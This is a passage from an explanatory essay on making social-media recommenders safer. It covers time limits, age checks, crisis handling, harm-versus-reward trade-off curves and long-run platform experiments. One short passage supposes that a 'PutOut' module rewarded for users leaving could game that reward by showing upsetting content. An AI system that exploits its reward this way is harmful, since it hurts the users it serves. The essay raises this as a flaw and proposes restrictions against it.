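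The Commission then issued preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook. PPC Land reports that it accused them in April of failing to keep out children under 13, and in July cited infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications in its findings on addictive design. None of these findings is final, so they don't yet oblige the companies to change anything.

Rules about features can help a user stop after ten minutes, while a time limit might not take effect for two hours. But it is hard to decide which features are harmful. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance from those they would rather not have but use in the moment. Both increase viewing time, so a platform can't use its usual data to tell them apart. It could ask users to choose their settings for the following week and compare those choices with what they do when the feature is available.

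### A recommender that is rewarded when users leave

A system could also learn when to let someone go. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a recommender made of two bandits with opposite rewards:

| Module | Reward of +1 | Reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutIn | The user accepts a recommendation | The user rejects it |
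| PutOut | The user avoids more content | The user continues for a long time |

Both modules give recent results more weight, so that they can follow changes in a user's preferences. The simulated users also learn. Each one values an action as a mixture of planning and habit:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The same feed can trap one user but not another, depending on the weight β each gives to planning over habit. Suppose habit gives scrolling a value of 0.8, planning gives it −0.4 because of the later consequences, and stopping is worth zero. A user with β = 0.2 values scrolling at 0.56 and continues, while a user with β = 0.8 values it at −0.16 and stops.

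In the simulation, a brief visit to the platform has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have harmful after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender that only maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive usually ended up in a pattern the researchers classed as addicted, while users who found most content non-addictive gradually left.

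Adding PutOut led more users into a balanced pattern of alternating between the platform and healthier activities. But many users eventually left altogether, which no commercial platform would accept. Making PutIn learn more slowly helped, because PutOut then had more time to discourage long sessions. The best version used feedback from each module to update both, which substantially reduced addiction and kept more users in the balanced pattern. This version still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

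These results show that a system can both pursue engagement and discourage long sessions, if people behave like the simulated users. Livella and colleagues acknowledge that the data are synthetic, that the user model is simple, and that some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

PutOut also gets +1 whenever a user avoids content, whatever the reason, which would be a flaw on a real platform. It could earn this reward by switching to dull videos, but also by showing something so upsetting that the user closes the app. A safer version would restrict PutOut to a short list of harmless actions, such as ending autoplay or showing a natural stopping point, and would measure how users felt afterwards.

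### Time is a poor proxy for harm

The 5,000 people the feed harmed in the earlier example watched for 90 minutes a day, so a two-hour limit would never affect them. A one-hour limit would cut their viewing by a third, but they could still spend the remaining hour on videos about loneliness.

TikTok's own documents suggest that a feed can become harmful in less than an hour. One employee who tested the app reached a "negative" filter bubble, a feed dominated by sad material, in 20 minutes. According to another document, users enter filter bubbles in general after 30 minutes of continuous use. By contrast, a teenager who spends three hours on a video call with a friend may be doing well, which is a good reason for Meta's exemption for messaging.

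This objection is correct, so time limits cannot be the main protection against harmful content. They are better suited to harm caused by the time spent, such as lost sleep. A night-time block targets that harm more precisely than a daily limit, since 30 minutes at 2 a.m. on a school night can do more damage than an extra hour on a Saturday afternoon. A time limit also caps exposure when every other safeguard has failed, which is valuable even if the cap is high.

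No particular time limit has an obvious scientific basis. Kentucky claims in its lawsuit that an average user is likely to become addicted to TikTok in under 35 minutes. It took TikTok's finding that people form a habit after 260 videos and assumed that each video lasts eight seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take 130 minutes. Forming a habit also isn't the same as becoming addicted. A platform should test several limits and compare outcomes such as sleep and mood, particularly among its heaviest users.

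### Users can move to another app

Suppose a limit cuts a teenager's Instagram use from three hours a day to two, and she spends 45 minutes of the lost hour on TikTok. Meta's figures show a fall of 60 minutes, but her total time on the two apps has fallen by only 15, and the feed she moved to may be worse.

Meta says teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". It has a commercial interest in saying so, because it wants its competitors to face the same limits. But Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports that researchers also think the settlement will work only if the other platforms join.

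The settlement gives states a financial incentive to get Meta's rivals to accept equivalent rules. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all do so, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app, and the states can receive about $5 billion more, provided that further conditions on payments by those rivals are met. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since settled with Alabama on terms that look similar, and will pay that state another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too.

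Switching to other apps weakens the case for a limit on one app but doesn't eliminate it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the 22-minute fall was in total use of all the apps studied, so people can't simply have moved from Facebook to YouTube. However, the study didn't include TikTok, and adults who want to cut down may be less inclined to switch than teenagers who don't. A phone-level limit covering all feeds together would address switching more directly.

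Limits that apply to everyone may be easier to accept. Teenagers stay on an app partly because their friends are there, so a teenager who leaves alone misses more than they would if their friends all left at the same time.

### Checking ages costs privacy

To apply limits for minors, a company must know which users are minors. California's approach relies first on the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age during setup and passes an age bracket to each app. This reveals less than an identity document. However, PPC Land reports that Google's privacy policy director criticised a similar plan in 2025 because it would give age data to millions of developers. A chatbot used through a web browser may not receive an age bracket. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed rules would then allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that prove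 only whether someone is a minor, but would not let users simply state their age.

Meta's settlement allows commercial age checks to misclassify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and allows Meta's own methods to misclassify up to 14% in the first year. Those teenagers could then have no time limit. Adults misclassified as teenagers are placed under the rules meant for teenagers, and stay under them if they refuse a further check.

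SB 1119 lets a company avoid checking everyone's age by applying the child protections to all users and changing the default settings only for those it knows to be adults. Only adults who want more than two hours a day then have to give up some privacy to prove their age. That seems a fair compromise for a two-hour limit, but it would be much harder to defend for a 20-minute one. In all these cases, the company should keep only the result of the check and delete the document or photograph.

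### A limit can cut off someone who needs help

If a teenager takes 58 minutes to tell a chatbot that she wants to die, a one-hour session limit will cut her off two minutes later, just as she is asking for help.

The time-limit clause of SB 1119 makes no exception for this situation. The law also requires a crisis protocol that refers the child to a helpline. If the company sees a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline. A company can comply with both the time limit and the crisis rules by keeping the helpline connection available after the ordinary chat has closed. Regulators should also make clear that a chatbot may finish a handover to a person when the hour runs out, because a company might otherwise program it to stop for fear of breaking the limit.

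For less urgent cases, warnings ten and five minutes before the end would let the user finish a conversation, and the chatbot could avoid raising a painful subject just before the session ends. Like a shut-off, a limit should leave the rest of the service working. Meta's exemption for messaging partly does this, but harmful messages can still reach a teenager after the feed has closed, so protections against unwanted contact have to stay on for messaging.

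## Weighing lost average performance against harm prevented

Filters, default policies and session limits are meant to reduce severe harm, but they all lower average reward. A platform can measure this loss by building the same system with several different harm limits and comparing the results.

### The trade-off curve

1. Choose a measure of severe harm and a series of harm limits, from loose to strict.
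2. For each limit, find the policy with the highest mean reward that meets it. Then estimate its mean and its harm on fresh data, to avoid the optimiser's curse.
3. Plot mean reward against severe harm. Discard every dominated policy, meaning one that another policy beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
4. For each neighbouring pair that remains, divide the reward lost by the number of cases prevented.

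Here are invented results for a filter on a feed with a million users:

| Filter | Severe cases a week | Mean weekly benefit | Units given up per further case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.800 | – |
| Loose | 3,000 | 0.798 | 1 |
| Keyword blocklist | 2,000 | 0.780 | discard |
| Medium | 1,500 | 0.792 | 4 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 0.782 | 20 |
| Very strict | 800 | 0.760 | 110 |

The medium filter has a higher mean and fewer severe cases than the blocklist, so the blocklist can be ruled out. Among the other options, preventing each further case means giving up more performance than the last. Compared with no filter, the strict filter reduces performance by an average of 4.5 units per case prevented, but by 20 units for each of the last 500 cases. The mean already includes what the harmed people lose, so these figures are in addition to that loss. A designer willing to give up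 50 units per case would choose the strict filter.

The price is also the multiplier λ from the section on objectives. Let M(ε) be the highest mean that any policy can reach while keeping the probability of severe harm within ε. Then, wherever the curve is smooth,

λ = dM/dε

At a given λ, the algorithm accepts only changes that gain more than λ units per extra case, so it stops where the slope is λ. With a limit of 1,200 cases, the platform could give some users the medium filter and the rest the strict one, and λ would be 20.

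Chow and colleagues' methods adjust λ during training, so the designer gets a policy as well as an estimate of how much average performance would be lost by tightening the limit slightly. If λ is zero, the limit isn't reducing average performance, and the designer can probably tighten it. However, the proofs guarantee only a locally optimal policy, so another policy may prevent the same harm with a smaller loss. The proofs also assume that some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit.

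Which policies stay on the curve can depend on how harm is measured. Giving policy A to 10% of users and B to the rest severely harms 1,000 people, as C does, and has a mean of 0.70900 against C's 0.70925, so C narrowly stays on the curve. But C's cases are more severe. If the plot instead counts the units people lose beyond 10, C does as much harm as giving A to 30% of users and B to the rest, and that mixture has a higher mean, 0.727, so C drops off the curve. A designer should therefore draw the curve for at least two measures, one for how many people the policy harms and one for how badly.

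### Moving from A to B

In the first section's example, moving from A to B takes 0.30 units a week from each of 990,000 people (297,000 in total) and gives 20.7 to each of the 10,000 harmed people (207,000 in total). The mean falls by 0.09, or 11%. For each severe case prevented, 99 other people lose 29.7 units between them, and the platform's total falls by 9 units.

Let w be the number of units of benefit to the rest that one unit to the harmed is worth. The move is right if

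w × 207,000 ≥ 297,000, so w ≥ 1.43

This is slightly below the 1.45 in the discussion of the priority view because the extra weight there applied only to the part of each outcome below zero. Here it applies to the whole gain from −20 to +0.70.

A weight of 1.43 is modest, and most people would probably give more to someone at −20. But the answer depends heavily on how many people A harms. If that share is p, the move requires a weight of at least 0.30(1 − p) / (20.7p):

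| Share of users A harms | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 1.43% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.43 |
| 0.5% | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 14.5 |
| 0.01% | 145 |

In the last row, nearly 10,000 people each give up 0.30 units to protect one person. Someone who still feels sure that B is right may believe the harm is worse than −20. If so, the remedy is to correct the score.

The move also cuts most users' benefit by 30%, much more than the 11% fall in the mean. Better information would greatly reduce this loss. If the platform could identify a group of 20,000 people that included all 10,000 vulnerable users, it could give B to that group and A to everyone else. The 10,000 people in the group who didn't need protection would lose 3,000 units in total, and the mean would rise to 0.994. Money spent on identifying vulnerable users can therefore do more good than a stricter limit, as long as the platform doesn't use the same information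 to hold their attention.

### Who bears the cost

The efficiency cost is one number, but it combines losses to different people.

A conservative bandit learns more slowly and so has extra regret, and a small τ slows learning because the system must wait for enough tail results. Users who arrive before the system has found the better policy therefore get the default for longer, though they are also the users a faster system would have experimented on.

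Duller recommendations affect everyone whose feed changes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a six-month field experiment with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension gave some of them one of five alternative rankings meant to reduce political hostility. Hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Experiences worsened most under the ranking that added news (0.068) and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes (0.064). The researchers suggest that some rankings removed posts people valued. They found no effect on well-being.

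Lost revenue falls on the company and on the people who earn money from its feed. Users can be worse off without revenue falling. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a leaked report on a 2018 test in which a researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of Facebook users. Engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, yet Facebook made more money. A safer ranking may also cost the company nothing. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that we can't assume every platform already has the best available trade-off between business and social goals. In the terms used here, some current policies are probably dominated.

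The remaining loss is useful content that the platform withholds from the people it is protecting. A filter that hides every video about loneliness from a viewer with depression also hides any that might have persuaded her to call a friend. Crude filters can even suppress better material more than worse material. Social Media Today reports that when Facebook demoted political content, views of what the company considered high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less.

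This last loss is easy to miss because the protected group is small. If 5,000 people in a million each lose one unit of useful content a week, the mean falls by only 0.005 units. The platform should therefore measure that group's outcomes separately, including what its members can no longer find.

### What long platform experiments found

Most product tests last two weeks or less, so they may measure a temporary cost. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected evidence on longer tests from a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, had done the same for ranking. These are the results closest to the question here:

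| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| YouTube lowered "trashy" or tabloid-style videos in its ranking | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and passed the comparison group's by three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from ranking, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

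In all three cases, the version with less low-quality material or fewer interruptions performed worse at first but better later, so a two-week test would probably have favoured the wrong version. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

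Not every safeguard should be expected to recover its lost average performance in this way. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and that publications exaggerate how common they are because they make better stories. At Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests. Reversals tend to involve changes to content quality, which is encouraging for filters, but the published accounts do not give the size of the later gains. The YouTube figures come from a company executive quoted in a book.

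Cutting notifications looks like the first step that would lose the least average performance. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram began sending notifications only when they made a real difference to what a user did, instead of whenever a click was likely. It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

Abandoning ranking by predicted engagement usually lowers engagement far more. In 2018, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent on Facebook by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a 2022 paper. However, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) cites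 a seven-week experiment on X in which the effect on engagement was mild and not statistically significant.

Chronological feeds weren't clearly safer either. In the 2020 tests, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking also contained quality filters. If untrustworthy posts are the harm being measured, the chronological feed is worse than the normal ranking on both harm and average performance.

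These experiments all measured use rather than severe harm, so someone who can't stop watching distressing videos counts as a retained user. A safeguard that helps that person stop will look like a loss at every time horizon. In the earlier example, returning the 5,000 vulnerable viewers from 90 minutes a day to 60 would cut total viewing by 0.25%, and no long-run recovery should be expected or wanted. Cunningham and colleagues mention one design that targets the tail, a change to YouTube's recommender meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. This is close to using CVaR at τ = 5%, with exposure as the loss.

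### When caution raises the average

Caution can also increase average performance when data are limited. Suppose a log contains one video that the old policy showed 10,000 times, with a click rate of 10%, and 100 videos that it showed ten times each, with true click rates of 5%. Each of the 100 has about a 9% chance of getting two or more clicks in ten showings, which makes its measured rate at least 20%. At least one of them will almost certainly do so. A system that picks the highest measured rate will then choose a video whose true click rate is half that of the familiar one.

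A pessimistic system subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each video's observed click rate and picks the video with the highest result. With the 95% margin from the CVaR-UCB example, the familiar video scores 0.10 − 0.014 = 0.086. A video with ten showings has a margin of 0.43, so it needs at least six clicks to beat that score. The chance that any of the 100 gets that many is about 1 in 3,600.

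This kind of caution improved recommendations in simulations by Jeunen and Goethals. The gains were greatest when the old policy had made few random choices, the training data were limited and there were many items to recommend, as is the case on most real platforms. The survey *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that caution reduced how far the results fell short of predictions, but that the best amount of caution can be hard to find.

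Theoretical results are less one-sided. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that pessimistic, neutral and even optimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case performance when they learn from a fixed log. Pessimism does well if the log has plenty of data on at least one good option. If the log covers three of ten items well, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism for at least 119 of the 120 possible sets of three. But if the log covers only bad options, a pessimistic rule picks one of those over good options with little data.

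This exception matters for vulnerable users. Most of the system's data on the viewer with depression comes from sad videos, because it has mostly shown her those. A pessimistic system may therefore keep choosing them over a comedy it has rarely shown her, even if its reward measures real benefit. Pessimism about reward guards against overrated items, but protecting her requires a separate limit on harm.

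### The case against heavy caution

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic rule stays close to existing data, while an optimistic one explores beyond it. A platform that is pessimistic everywhere will rarely show new work by unknown creators, and it won't learn which of that work its users would have loved.

Delay has a cost too. Suppose a new policy would give each of a million users 0.10 more units a week than the default. Each week of further testing then costs them 100,000 units. Whether that is worth paying depends on which harms the platform has already ruled out:

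| Harm still possible, with a 10% chance that it is real | Expected loss from a week's full release | Weight needed to justify a week's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users lose 20.7 units | 20,700 units | 4.8 |
| 0.01% of users lose 20.7 units | 207 units | 480 |

The first row supports a small trial before release, since observing no cases of harm among about 300 people is enough to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The second row is a strong argument against withholding the policy from everyone else for months while testing for rarer harm in a small trial. A wide release with an automatic shut-off would give most users the benefit sooner. A designer who believes no ordinary benefit can outweigh severe harm will reject this calculation, but should then say how many people must wait, and for how long.

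The argument for launching a new feed quickly is strongest when the current one is harmful. If the current feed severely harms 5,000 people a week and the new one would harm 2,500, each week of delay to verify the new feed means 2,500 more people are severely harmed.
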